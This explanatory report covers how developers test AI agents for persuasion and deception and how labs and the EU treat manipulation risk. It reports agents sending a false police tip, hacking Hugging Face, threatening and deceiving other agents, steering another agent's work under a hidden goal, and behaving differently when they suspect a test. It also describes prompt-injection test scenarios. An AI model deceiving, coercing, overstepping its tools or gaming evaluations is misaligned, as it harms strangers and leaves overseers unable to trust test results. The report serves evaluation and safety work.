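Other counts have their own problems. Anderson reports that OpenAI disclosed six reports of "unexpected or concerning" model behaviour in September, but a company's disclosures depend on what it looks for and decides to publish. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a public monitor of AI incidents and hazards. One of its entries, *Anthropic Finds Claude AI Can Engage in Deceptive and Harmful Behaviors* (2026), concerns laboratory simulations and states that no real-world harm occurred, so a total that includes such entries can't show how often agents harm people.

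The known cases are also a biased sample. The tip came to light because Anthropic searched its own records, and the article because the agent announced it to a man who had a blog. If detectives had believed the tip, it would have looked like any other tip that led nowhere. An AI expert, whom Mint quotes from Reuters, suspects leading companies have had other incidents they haven't detected or disclosed. He gives no number, but any count would be most likely to miss the successful deceptions.

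Milder falsehoods may be fairly common. Most of the AI Village agents' emails to charities and games journalists contained some. That was one experiment with a handful of agents, too few to establish a general rate. But it suggests that it isn't rare for an agent to send a stranger something untrue, and that the Philadelphia case was unusual because the false message went to a murder inquiry.

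## How to test a persuasive agent

Known incidents can't show how often agents mislead people. A developer can learn more by trying to provoke the behaviour before release. No single test is enough, because an agent that argues very well might refuse to do so on harmful subjects, and one that argues poorly might still send a false tip to the police.

Researchers use five main kinds of test, and each can mislead in its own way.

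| Test | What it measures | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised trial with people | How far the agent changes attitudes or behaviour | Consent, payment and small stakes make it unlike real life |
| Willingness test | Whether a model tries to persuade when someone asks it to | A refusal may disappear when the request is reworded |
| Simulated campaign | Whether agents coordinate, and how far their posts travel | Software plays the audience |
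| Influence between agents | Whether one agent can change what another does | Results depend on which models are paired |
| Whole task on a simulated internet | What an agent does with its tools over many steps | The simulation contains only what its designers thought of |

### Randomised trials with people

Only a trial with people can establish a persuasive effect. The main practical question is how many participants to recruit, because people's answers differ for many reasons unrelated to the persuader.

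The usual formula for the number of people in each group, or arm, is

$$n = \frac{2\sigma^2 (1.96 + 0.84)^2}{\delta^2}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers spread around the average, and $\delta$ is the smallest difference the researchers want to detect. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, a one-in-20 chance of reporting a difference when there is none. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, a four-in-five chance of detecting a real difference of size $\delta$.

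If answers on a 0–100 scale have a standard deviation of 20, researchers who want to detect a difference of 2 points need 2 × 20² × 2.8² / 2², or about 1,570 people per arm.

Because $\delta$ is squared, detecting small effects requires very large samples. A 5-point difference takes only about 250 people per arm, but a 1-point difference takes about 6,300. Personalisation added 0.43 points in the 2025 study by Hackenburg's team. Detecting an effect of that size with the same assumptions would take about 34,000 people per arm, so if an experiment with a few hundred participants finds no benefit from personalisation, that is almost no evidence against one this small.

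Asking people about their attitudes beforehand greatly reduces the number of participants a trial needs. If their answers before and after have a correlation of 0.8, adjusting for the first answer removes 64% of the variance and cuts the required sample from 1,570 people per arm to about 565.

Yes-or-no outcomes need a slightly different formula, but small differences still require large samples. To distinguish a 5% click rate from a 10% one, researchers need about 430 people per arm. With groups of about 25, the 2024 phishing experiment could reliably detect only differences of around 35 percentage points or more from the experts' click rate.

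Ethical limits restrict what a trial can measure. Participants have to agree to take part and be free to leave. Researchers sometimes hide whether a participant's conversation partner is an AI, but they should explain this afterwards and correct any false claims the AI made. They can't try to persuade anyone to commit violence or hand over their savings, so they use harmless substitutes, such as asking participants to give away a £1 bonus or install an app. They then have to judge how well the substitute predicts the real decision. The University of Zurich's researchers avoided an artificial setting by arguing with Reddit users without asking for their consent, which wronged those users.

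Trials are also slow. By the time a team has recruited several thousand people and analysed the results, the developer may have replaced the model. Most developers will therefore need faster, cheaper tests for routine use, with an occasional trial as a check.

### Does the model try?

A model that can persuade people of something harmful may still refuse to do so. *It's the Thought That Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Attempt to Persuade Eval, which measures a model's willingness to try, regardless of whether it succeeds.

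Researchers instruct one model to persuade a second model, which plays the part of a person. The two converse over several turns on topics ranging from conspiracy theories and political controversies to things almost everyone considers harmful. A third model reads the persuader's messages and judges whether each is an attempt to persuade. Because no people take part, researchers can test topics that would be unethical to test on people, and can repeat the test on every new model.

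Kowal and colleagues found that many models, both open-weight and closed, often attempted persuasion on harmful topics. Jailbreaking, or wording a request to get around a model's safeguards, could increase the rate of attempts. A low rate of attempts on plainly worded requests is therefore only weak evidence that a determined user would fail to elicit them.

The scoring model may also mistake a neutral explanation for advocacy or miss a subtle attempt to persuade. More importantly, the persuader has been told to persuade, so the score measures how the model responds to attempted misuse and is weak evidence of whether it would manipulate someone unasked.

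Models released since then still differ widely in willingness. Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Inter-Agent Influence*, told models to persuade, deceive or coerce another agent. When told to coerce, Claude Opus 4.6 made threats in 17 runs and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in four, out of more than 2,200 runs each. In most settings, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Grok 4.20 and Kimi K2.6 threatened the other agent nearly every time. Sonnet 4.6 rarely made threats but was among the most effective models at steering another agent by persuasion, so a developer has to test each kind of influence separately.

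Smith and colleagues also report two effects that are easy to confuse. One is the effect of giving a model the instruction, whether or not it obeys. The other is the effect in the runs where it actually tried. For example, suppose an attempt raises the chance of success by 30 percentage points but the model refuses two thirds of the time. Giving the instruction then raises success by only 10 points. The 10 points describe what a misuser gets from the model today, and the 30 points are a rough guide to what they might get if they found a way round the refusals. (It is only rough because the runs in which a model agrees to try may also be the easier ones.)

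### Campaigns with simulated audiences

Testing a covert campaign on real voters would be indefensible, so some researchers simulate a small social network, fill it with agents and tell some of them to campaign.

Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, carried out the University of Southern California study in which agents copied their teammates' most successful posts. Ten agents promoted a political candidate and a hashtag. Another 40 played ordinary users, half of them sympathetic to the campaign and half opposed. The researchers compared three versions:

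- The campaign agents knew only their goal.
- They also knew who their teammates were.
- They knew their teammates and, every five rounds, reviewed their results and proposed strategies. A separate agent counted the proposals and returned the five most popular.

| Average over three runs | Goal only | Goal and teammates | Deliberation as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of possible links between campaign agents that formed | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
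| Overlap in the posts that campaign agents re-shared | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| Re-shares by ordinary agents, per campaign post | 0.75 | 1.02 | 1.19 |
| Comments by ordinary agents, per campaign post | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.33 |

Orlando and colleagues conclude that agents who merely know their teammates coordinate almost as well as agents who deliberate and vote. This holds for the links the agents formed with each other but less well for the other measures. Knowing the teammates produced about 60% of the full gain in re-shares by ordinary agents and less than half of the gain in overlap. With only ten campaign agents, the network of links was also nearly complete without deliberation, so deliberation could improve it only slightly.

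The agents may have had more help coordinating than the conclusion suggests. The paper's main text says that they received no explicit guidelines for coordinating, but its appendix says the prompt naming their teammates added "explicit instructions for coordination". A future experiment could settle this by giving one group only their teammates' names.

Ordinary agents had an overlap score of 0.11, far below even the least coordinated campaign agents, so the teamwork left the kind of behavioural trace that Meta looks for in detection. However, the campaign agents had no instructions to hide, which a real operator would give them.

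None of this shows whether anyone changed their mind. Olejnik, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *IO Factory*, attempt to include that step. Three of them also worked on the *Science* paper about malicious swarms. Their simulator takes a campaign through ten phases, from reconnaissance to evaluation, and records which simulated civilians see which posts. Each civilian has a number from 0 to 10 for a belief such as trust in public institutions. When a civilian sees a relevant post, the number changes by

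$$\Delta = p \times \tau \times u \times r \times \lambda \times d \times \gamma$$

A judge model estimates how persuasive the post is ($p$), which direction it pushes ($d$) and how confident the judge is in that reading ($\gamma$). The other terms are the civilian's trust in the source ($\tau$), a personal weight ($u$), a discount for posts they have seen before ($r$) and how quickly this belief changes ($\lambda$).

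The researchers ran the simulation 13 times with 10,000 civilians and 1,000 campaign agents, and 13 times with the same civilians and no campaign. Compared with the runs without a campaign, support for eating insects and trust in Russia each rose by 0.13 points. In a separate campaign, trust in public institutions fell by 0.34.

These differences are statistically significant, but that only means the simulator produces them consistently. The researchers chose $\lambda$ in advance. If they had doubled it, every post would have moved its reader twice as far (unless the reader was already near the end of the scale), and the result would have been just as significant. Olejnik and colleagues state that their figures do not estimate real-world persuasion.

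Asking a model how each simulated user would react avoids a fixed formula but has a similar weakness. Buitrago López, Montoro Aguilera and colleagues (2026) did this with 1,000 agents in *Execution and assessment of agentic influence operations in simulated social networks*, varying the campaign's share of the agents from 0% to 45%. A new narrative reached more than 80% of ordinary agents only when the campaign controlled about 30% of all accounts, a share no real operation on a large platform could hope to control.

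Agreement with the narrative fell over time even in runs without any campaign accounts, and a small campaign only slowed the fall. Without those runs for comparison, the campaign would have seemed to backfire. Buitrago López and colleagues also report that replying to a dominant narrative with a competing one changed beliefs more than spreading a new narrative or amplifying an existing one. But each tactic used a narrative on a different topic, so the topic may explain the difference.

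A simulated audience predicts how people will react, and repeating the simulation makes that prediction more precise but not more accurate. If one model plays every user, they all share its quirks, whereas some people in a real audience will misread the post, dislike its author or never see it. To show that an agent affects people, researchers would have to compare the predicted changes with changes measured in people. Simulations are more useful for studying the agents themselves, such as whether they coordinate without being told to. They also let researchers test tools that detect influence campaigns, because the researchers know which accounts belong to the campaign.

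### Can one agent steer another?

Agents increasingly deal with other agents, and tests of these interactions don't need to simulate the target, because the target is a model. Smith and colleagues had two agents negotiate a meeting time for their users. When the agent trying to influence the other was told to negotiate fairly, it got its preferred time in 2.7% of runs.

| Instruction to the influencing agent | Got its preferred time | No meeting agreed |
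|---|---|---|
| Persuade | 36.3% | 34.9% |
| Deceive | 69.7% | 13.4% |
| Coerce | 53.5% | 44.7% |

(The coercion runs allowed fewer turns, which probably raised the share that ended without a meeting.)

Persuasion did very well on the measure in the first column, but its average effect was close to zero when the researchers scored each negotiation from 0 to 1, with 0 for no agreement. The persuading agent often turned down a reasonable compromise and ended up with no meeting. Deception worked better because the other agent usually accepted the false claim and gave way.

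In another test, two agents sharing a forum worked on a research problem, and one had a hidden goal of sending the other in an unproductive direction. As a result, the share of runs in which the other agent changed direction rose by an average of 21 percentage points. The increase was more than 62 points when both agents were Claude Sonnet 4.6, while several other models had little or no effect. In three further settings, one agent needed another's approval. When agents were told to persuade without inventing anything, 57% of their transcripts contained a false claim.

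Because pairs differ so much, a safe result with one partner is weak evidence about another. Testing many pairs with only a few runs each doesn't solve the problem, because smaller effects are easily missed. With about 100 runs per arm, Smith and colleagues could reliably detect an effect in any one pair only if it was at least roughly 13 to 25 points.

Influence can also pass through agents that have no persuasive goal. *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) reports 4,400 simulations in networks of 18 to 42 agents, where one or two agents argued for a policy position. After each round, the researchers asked each of the other agents a question with seven possible answers and recorded the probability the model gave to each answer, which can reveal a change too small to alter its final choice. When two persuaders competed, agents tended to move towards whichever one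 they had just read. Posts that other agents relayed had a smaller but measurable effect.

The agents' messages rarely revealed these changes. Only 0.18% announced a reversal of opinion, although 12.4% showed some softening. Testers who read only the messages would therefore miss most of the changes. They also need to record what each agent saw and did, and ask it repeatedly about its position. However, each agent in the simulation was told its current stance as part of its role, so some of the changes may come from the model playing its assigned part.

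Persuasive text might affect an agent's work on an unrelated task. Jeong, Houmansadr and colleagues (2026) argued with agents about a controversial subject, then gave them an ordinary web research task. These agents took 56% longer and visited 16.3% more websites than agents that had a neutral chat first.

Persuasion may not explain this difference, because agents that had no chat at all behaved more like those exposed to persuasion. They took 83 seconds on average, compared with 96 after persuasion and 61 after neutral chat, and visited about as many websites as the persuasion group. The neutral chat may instead have made agents less thorough. This comparison shows why such tests should include a group that receives no chat. The results were also similar whether or not an agent had changed its stated opinion, and they came mainly from GPT-4.1 nano, a small model.

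Jeong and colleagues found a clearer effect when they wrote a belief directly into the prompt. Agents told they held a belief averaged 3.2 searches, compared with 4.4 for agents told they rejected it and 4.3 for a neutral group. A stranger's argument on a web page might not have the same effect, because a developer's or user's prompt carries more authority.

### Whole tasks on a simulated internet

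The tests so far each measure a single ability. The Philadelphia tip and the attack on the software maintainer both happened during longer tasks, in which an agent had tools and chose its own steps. To find such behaviour, testers have to give an agent a whole task and monitor everything it does.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *International Joint Testing Exercise* (2026) shows how to set this up. The network brings together government testing bodies from countries including Singapore, Japan, Kenya and Britain. One part of the exercise tested agents for fraud and leaks of private information, in nine languages and three situations:

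- A user asks for something harmful, such as a fake passport. The agent passes if it refuses.
- A user asks for something harmless, but a file or web page contains a hidden instruction, for example to send the user's money to someone else. The agent passes if it doesn't follow the instruction.
- A user asks for something harmless that the agent could easily do in a harmful way, such as posting a list of messages when one of them contains a password. The agent passes if it leaves the password out or asks what to do.

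In the last two situations, refusing the harmless task also counts as a failure. Without this rule, an agent that refused everything would get a perfect score.

All the tools were imitations, so an agent could "send" money without moving any. The testers wrote the tools' responses by hand. Some existing tests have a language model invent the responses instead, which handles unexpected actions better but gives different agents different information. The testers assessed the whole record of each run, including the agent's reasoning, every tool it called and its final answer. Two other models and human reviewers judged each run. The reviewers could see the models' verdicts, which may have made the judgments more alike.

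Two lessons from the British test in July 2026 apply here. First, the instructions should state the agent's scope, including whom it may contact and whether it may use a false name. Otherwise, testers will argue afterwards about whether it broke a rule. Running some tasks without these statements is also useful, because many real users won't include them. Second, testers should record every action in a log the model can't control and watch that log during the run, even when they believe the agent can't leave the test environment.

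A simulated internet protects outsiders, but it contains only the pages its designers thought to include. Claude Haiku 4.5 sent its false tip because a random selection of real web pages included a police form. A designer who thought to add a police form to a simulation would probably also have told the model not to use it. Developers can reduce this problem by copying a large random sample of real pages into the simulation and changing every form so that submissions don't reach its owner.

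### What no incidents in 100 runs means

An agent that completes 100 test runs without deceiving anyone could still deceive people in about 3% of runs. At that rate, the chance of 100 clean runs would be 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%, which is roughly the cutoff for ruling out a rate by the usual 95% standard.

There is a convenient approximation for any number of runs, often called the rule of three:

$$\text{highest plausible rate} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

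In AISI's simulated hacking challenges, Claude Opus 5.5 attacked no outsiders in 300 runs, but its true rate in that simulation could still be about 1%. To show that a rate is below one in 10,000, testers need about 30,000 clean runs. A single incident also doesn't show that an agent is much worse than one with no incidents. After one incident in 100 runs, the true rate could be as high as about 4.7%.

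Whether a low rate of misleading messages is acceptable depends on how many messages the agent sends. At a rate of 3%, an agent that sends ten messages a week would mislead someone about once every three weeks. At one in 10,000, a product that sends a million messages a day would still mislead people about 100 times a day.

The rule also assumes that the runs are independent and resemble real use. A hundred runs of one scenario give a good estimate for that scenario but hardly any information about others, so it is usually better to run many scenarios a few times each. Runs can also affect each other. In the British test, for example, later agents found and used accounts an earlier agent had left behind.

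Testers can find rare behaviour faster by making it more likely, for example by giving the agent a task it can't complete honestly. If the agent deceives someone in 5% of those runs, the developer has learned what to look for. But the 5% applies only to such tasks. To estimate how often they would lead to deception in real use, the developer would also need to know how often users set them.

### When the model suspects a test

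All these calculations assume that the agent would behave the same way outside the test. Evaluation awareness undermines that assumption. If a model behaves well because it recognises the test, even 30,000 clean runs don't show how it would behave in real use.

The error can be in either direction, as Smith and colleagues acknowledge about their own results, and it probably differs between kinds of test. A direct request to recruit for a terrorist group looks like a safety test, so a model may refuse it more firmly than usual. In a persuasion trial, a model could hold back and appear less capable than it is. In a simulated campaign, it may treat the exercise as a game.

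Testers can search the model's reasoning for remarks about being tested and question it afterwards. Neither is enough, since Claude Mythos 5 rarely mentioned that it might be in a test during AISI's simulation but identified the test's purpose nearly half the time when asked. It is more informative to run the same task in several versions, some more realistic than others. If the agent behaves worse in the more realistic versions, the results from the less realistic ones are too optimistic. Unchanged behaviour is reassuring, though all the versions might still look artificial to the model.

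The best check is to keep measuring the agent's behavior after release, when most of its tasks are real work rather than tests. This only helps if the developer keeps logs, has someone review a random sample of them, and starts with few enough users and permissions that the first mistakes are small.

### A test plan for an email and browsing assistant

A developer might build an assistant for small businesses that reads a customer's email, looks things up on the web and drafts replies. At first, the customer has to press "send". If the developer then wants the assistant to do more on its own, they can connect each test to one permission and decide beforehand what result would justify granting it. This is more useful than running every test and calculating an overall safety score, because the developer couldn't tell from the score what to change.

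The numbers below are illustrative. A real developer would set them according to how many customers it has and how much harm a mistake could do.

| Permission | Test | Grant it if | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply to people who wrote first | 3,000 varied tasks in simulated inboxes, some impossible to complete honestly | No invented identities, promises or other serious deception | The customer approves each reply |
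| Write to strangers | The same for first contacts, plus 500 reworded requests for scams and impersonation | No serious deception and no usable scam | The customer approves each first message, with a daily limit |
| Submit web forms | 3,000 tasks on copied real pages, including police, visa and complaint forms | No submission the customer didn't request | Software blocks submission until the customer confirms |
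| Send messages after reading outside text | 3,000 tasks with hidden instructions or persuasive claims in emails and pages | No private data sent and no stranger's order obeyed | Reading a stranger's text switches off sending until the customer approves |
| Make agreements with other agents | About 400 negotiations with honest agents and 400 with deceptive ones, for each common model | Deceptive agents gain less than 10 percentage points | The customer confirms every agreement |
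| Send fundraising or political messages | A trial with about 1,570 people per arm, comparing its messages with customers' own | Its extra effect is clearly below 2 points and its claims are at least as accurate | It may draft these messages but not send them |

The first permission is the least risky, because the recipients know the customer and can question anything odd. If none of the 3,000 runs contains serious deception, the rate in similar tasks is probably below 0.1%. With 20,000 customers each sending ten replies a day, that could still mean up to 200 seriously deceptive emails a day. The developer should therefore give the permission to perhaps 1% of customers first and review what the assistant sends. Ordinary factual errors will be more common, so the developer should estimate their rate separately and not expect it to be zero.

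The developer needs to block form submissions in software, because instructions alone didn't reliably stop Haiku 4.5 from submitting forms. If the assistant fails this test, the developer needs new pages for each retest after rewriting the prompt. On the same pages, a later version may pass by luck or because the developer has fitted the prompt to them.

The test with outside text matters most for this product. Any stranger can try to misuse an assistant that can read email from strangers, see private files and send messages. Even one leak in 3,000 tasks should be reason enough to withhold the permission, because an attacker who finds wording that works once can send it to every customer.

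In the negotiation and persuasion tests, finding no statistically significant difference isn't enough to pass. With 1,570 people per arm, the persuasion test has a margin of error of about 1.4 points either way. If the assistant's messages are an estimated 0.3 points more persuasive than the customers' own, the true difference is probably below 1.7 and the assistant passes. If the estimate is 1.0, the true difference could be as high as 2.4, so the assistant hasn't passed, even though the estimate isn't statistically different from zero. For the negotiations, 400 runs per arm are enough to detect a difference of 10 points, but the developer should also check the upper end of the margin of error before granting the permission.

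This plan leaves out simulated campaigns because each customer has one assistant and one email address. If the developer later let a customer run 50 assistants under different names, it would need to test whether assistants with the same goal coordinate. It should use the result to decide how many accounts one customer can have.

An agent needs the whole set of tests again whenever it gets a new model, even one its developer describes as safer, or a new tool. Tests run without access to payments, for example, don't show what the agent would do with that access.

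## How developers and the European Union treat manipulation risk

A test result changes little unless someone has decided beforehand how to respond to it. The largest AI developers make some of these decisions in safety frameworks, which list the dangerous capabilities a company tests for, the level at which each makes a model too risky to release as it is, and the safeguards the company must then add. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have similar rules for hacking and biological weapons but treat persuasion very differently.

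### Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

Persuasion was one of the original risk categories in OpenAI's framework. In the first version, OpenAI promised to keep improving its evaluations of every category it tracked. In 2024 it published persuasion ratings for several models, including GPT-4o and o1, which were both rated "medium". A model at the highest level, Critical, could convince almost anyone to act on a belief that went against their own interests, according to the old definition quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*.

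OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) replaced that version in April 2025 and dropped persuasion. It tracks biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. To qualify for tracking, a risk has to meet five criteria:

- There is a plausible path from the capability to severe harm.
- Tests can measure the capability in a way that closely follows the potential for that harm.
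- The harm is severe, which means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
- The outcome is new, in that nobody could achieve it at the same scale or cost with the tools of 2021.
- The harm is immediate, or nobody can feasibly put it right.

OpenAI says that persuasion doesn't meet its criteria but doesn't say which ones it fails. The most likely are severity and speed. Older Americans reported losing $4.9 billion to online fraud in 2024, a small fraction of the hundreds of billions of dollars that would count as severe, and most influence campaigns take months, which leaves time to respond. OpenAI's other reason is that many of the problems need society-wide solutions. It mentions its work on C2PA, a technical standard for recording where media came from, and its support for state laws on the same subject.

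OpenAI relies on rules and enforcement instead of a threshold. It restricts the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and it investigates misuse, which led it to ban the Russian group behind the Social Research Center. On 29 October 2026, it reorganised its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, around five values, including honesty and respect for people's ability to make their own decisions. But according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, OpenAI acknowledges that its current models do not yet fully reflect the new version.

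The framework still covers one form of persuasion, which is deceiving people when something like a cyberattack requires it. OpenAI still studies this as part of "long-range autonomy", a model's ability to carry out such an attack without human direction. The framework therefore covers an agent that tricks an employee into revealing a password, but not one that persuades people not to vote.

### What changed after the 2026 incidents

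In July 2026, during a test, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI (2026) responded with stricter monitoring, stronger barriers between its models and the internet, and more alignment training. It also promised to revise its Preparedness Framework. If its monitors now detect that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* reports that by November the monitoring covered all internal uses involving tools, and the company was training its models without live internet access.

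These changes address unintended action. Similar safeguards at Anthropic might have stopped the false tip to the Philadelphia police. But the changes do nothing about a customer who asks for a persuasive model, and the August announcement doesn't mention persuasion. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, still has three tracked categories, and persuasion isn't one of them.

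OpenAI's response to hacking risk is an example of how it treats a tracked category. On 7 August the company decided that a new model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, and it began monitoring every internal use of the model with tools. On 1 September it announced in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached that level and needed stronger safeguards. In principle, such a finding can delay a release until the safeguards are built. No finding about persuasion would trigger the same process.

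### Google DeepMind's threshold

In September 2025, five months after OpenAI's decision, Google DeepMind (2025) did the opposite and added harmful manipulation to its framework as a Critical Capability Level. Such a level is the point at which a model could contribute to severe harm unless the company adds safeguards. A representative told Axios that the company had developed new evaluations involving human participants (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025).

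The current version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is 3.1, from April. A model reaches the framework's manipulation level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in certain high-stakes contexts over the course of its interactions with people, and if severe harm could reasonably result. Google DeepMind labels the level exploratory and warns that it may change substantially.

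A test result leads to a decision in four steps:

1. Before the first public release of a new frontier model, staff run early-warning evaluations.
2. If the model reaches an alert threshold, which Google DeepMind sets so that it gets a warning before the critical level, experts assess how close the model is.
3. The company draws up a response plan. This usually means more safeguards, but if the model is still far from the critical level, the company can change the alert threshold instead.
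4. If the model has reached the critical level, staff write a safety case, a documented argument that the safeguards make the release acceptably safe. The company can't release the model until an internal governance body accepts the remaining risk.

The definition doesn't specify how many points an attitude must move, in how many people or for how long, so outsiders can't tell from a published experiment whether a model has reached the threshold. Akbulut and colleagues' nine studies, which Google DeepMind (2026) links to the new threshold, give a rough idea of where it lies. Gemini 3 Pro outdid static cards on two of the three topics, yet when Google released the model in November 2025, it reported that the model had not reached any critical level, so a measurable advantage over static cards is evidently not enough. A single number would also be hard to choose because the results depended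 so much on the topic.

Google DeepMind's manipulation level covers only misuse. Models that act against people's wishes come under a separate level for stealth and situational awareness, which concerns whether a model could undermine human control. An agent that misleads a stranger during a routine task, with no malicious user and no attempt to escape oversight, doesn't clearly fall under either level.

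### Anthropic's position

Anthropic acknowledged the risk from highly persuasive models in the 2024 and 2025 versions of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. It made no commitments about the risk because it thought researchers didn't yet understand the capability well enough. It rewrote the policy in early 2026. When OpenAI dropped persuasion from its own framework in April 2025, Zvi Mowshowitz complained that the other labs' frameworks had never included it.

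Anthropic has relied on usage rules and bans, as it did with the commercial service that ran more than 100 political personas on Claude. Since Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, its system cards have also included an alignment assessment, which looks for deception and other harmful behaviour that nobody asked for. The assessment measures the model's propensity for such behaviour, not how far it could shift people's views if a user told it to try.

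### The European code

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, requires companies that offer the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce any "systemic" risks and report serious incidents. A code of practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to comply. Its signatories must all assess four systemic risks: harmful manipulation, cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

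The code defines manipulation as strategically distorting what people believe or do by targeting large populations or high-stakes decision-makers. Signatories have to analyse this risk for each model, set measurable risk tiers for it, and hold back any model if they can't justify its risk as acceptable. They also send their framework and a report on each model to the Commission's AI Office.

OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral all signed the code in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which covers manipulation. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. No major Chinese developer was on the Commission's first list of signatories. A company that refuses to sign still has the same legal duties, but must show in some other way that it meets them.

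OpenAI therefore has to consider manipulation in Europe even though its own framework leaves it out. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it meets the European rules and a similar Californian law. In it, harmful manipulation includes influence operations and election interference. The company sets out three tiers each for hacking, weapons and loss of control, with examples, but none for manipulation. There, OpenAI says only that its approach is exploratory and that monitoring after release may work better than evaluating models beforehand.

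This seems to conflict with the code's requirement for measurable tiers. The published document is a summary, so the version OpenAI gives the Commission may contain more. If it doesn't, manipulation is the only specified risk for which OpenAI has not stated a point at which it would stop.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to act on such gaps. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and order a company to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the market. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Since February 2025 the Act has also banned AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways that cause significant harm. The ban doesn't require anyone to measure how well a model could manipulate people.

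### Where the same result would lead

| Rule | What triggers it | What has to follow |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI on hacking | A finding that a model has High or Critical capability | Safeguards before release if High, and already during development if Critical |
| OpenAI on persuasion | Signs of misuse | Investigation and account bans |
| Google DeepMind on manipulation | An alert threshold, then the critical level | A response plan, then a safety case before release |
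| EU code on manipulation | The company's own assessment of each model | No release unless the company can justify the risk as acceptable |

Suppose a new model moved people's attitudes by 26 points in a conversation, twice the effect that AI had in the contest with professional canvassers. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework wouldn't require the company to test for this effect, or to act on the result if an employee tested for it anyway. At Google DeepMind, the result would probably trigger an alert, and experts would have to judge whether such an effect could lead to severe harm. Under the EU code, the company would have to consider the result in its assessment and explain to the Commission why the risk was acceptable.

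In all of these cases the developer makes the first judgment itself. In practice, the cases differ in whether the developer is required to make one and whether anyone outside can ask to see it.

### Is persuasion too diffuse for a threshold?

OpenAI's case for not setting a threshold for persuasion is better than its critics usually allow. A threshold makes sense when a capability leads fairly directly to a harm. If a model can walk a novice through making a known pathogen, for example, both the danger and the missing safeguard are obvious. Persuasion has no clear point at which it becomes dangerous, because the same ability helps a doctor convince a patient to take their medicine, and the harm depends on who uses it, on whom and for what. The worst operations of 2026 also needed little persuasive ability. The Russian group got its story into the press with a forged email to schools. A persuasion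 test before release would not have revealed this, but OpenAI exposed the whole operation by watching what its customers did with ChatGPT.

Tests before release are also becoming less reliable. Zvi notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, citing the system card, that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than its predecessor. This makes evidence from real use more valuable.

The critics' reply is that bans come too late and reach too few people. Zvi accepts that society has to provide much of the response to persuasion, but argues that this doesn't relieve OpenAI of its own part. His more telling objection is that persuasion isn't even a research category now. OpenAI created research categories for risks that fail the five criteria but could still contribute to severe harm, and it commits to developing ways to measure them. Nuclear weapons are on that list. So the criteria may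 explain why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion, but they can't explain why it gave up the commitment to study how to measure it. (The company says that it continues to study persuasion, outside the framework.)

Google DeepMind's framework also weakens OpenAI's argument. It makes almost the same observation, that harm from manipulation develops more slowly and that society can defend itself, but uses it only to explain why it doesn't recommend costlier protection against theft of the model. It still keeps its threshold for manipulation.

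Developers who don't measure persuasion may also miss changes in it. Hackenburg's team attributed the newer GPT-4o's greater persuasiveness to post-training, so routine updates can make a model more persuasive unintentionally. According to Fortune (2025), Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, made a related complaint that the 2025 framework no longer requires safety tests of fine-tuned models, which have had additional training for a particular purpose.

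Some outside researchers would still measure persuasion if developers stopped. The UK AI Security Institute, Oxford and several other universities have produced most of the evidence so far. But outside researchers usually get a model only after its release.

The two sides are partly arguing about different things. Critics of a threshold object to blocking a release whenever a score passes some arbitrary number, but that objection doesn't apply to running the experiment and publishing the result. A trial with a few thousand people costs very little compared with training a frontier model, and it would show whether the effect is growing from one model to the next. At present there is a strong case for compulsory measurement but a weak one for an automatic stop, because nobody has shown how much harm corresponds to a given change in attitudes.

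### Models that anyone can download

Neither thresholds nor bans work well once a model's weights are public. The developer has no account to close, and it cannot add safeguards to copies that people have already downloaded if an evaluation later reveals a dangerous capability. The agents in the Iranian and Chinese campaigns reportedly ran on models with public weights.

Open-weight models can also give developers a reason to relax the rules for closed ones. Under Google DeepMind's framework, staff deciding on a release can consider whether other public models are equally capable and less protected, because releasing another capable model would then add little risk. Similarly, OpenAI may relax its protections in its tracked categories after another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI says so publicly, doesn't meaningfully increase the overall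 risk and stays more protective than the other developer. Each judgment may be reasonable on its own, but small open models can be trained to persuade about as well as some leading commercial ones, so a company could argue almost from the start that releasing its own persuasive model makes no difference to the risk.

The AI Act exempts open-source models from some of its duties unless the models pose systemic risk. The Commission can therefore pursue a company that publishes a powerful model in Europe, but it can't recall the model's files.

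A campaign that uses a downloaded model still needs accounts to reach its audience, and a platform can act against these without knowing which model wrote the posts. The platform can limit how much new accounts post or how many strangers they message, ask for stronger proof of identity when an account starts to behave like part of a network, and stop recommending posts whose popularity comes from suspicious accounts. The last measure is probably the most useful against propaganda because it limits how many people see the posts. It also does less damage than a ban when the platform has made a mistake.

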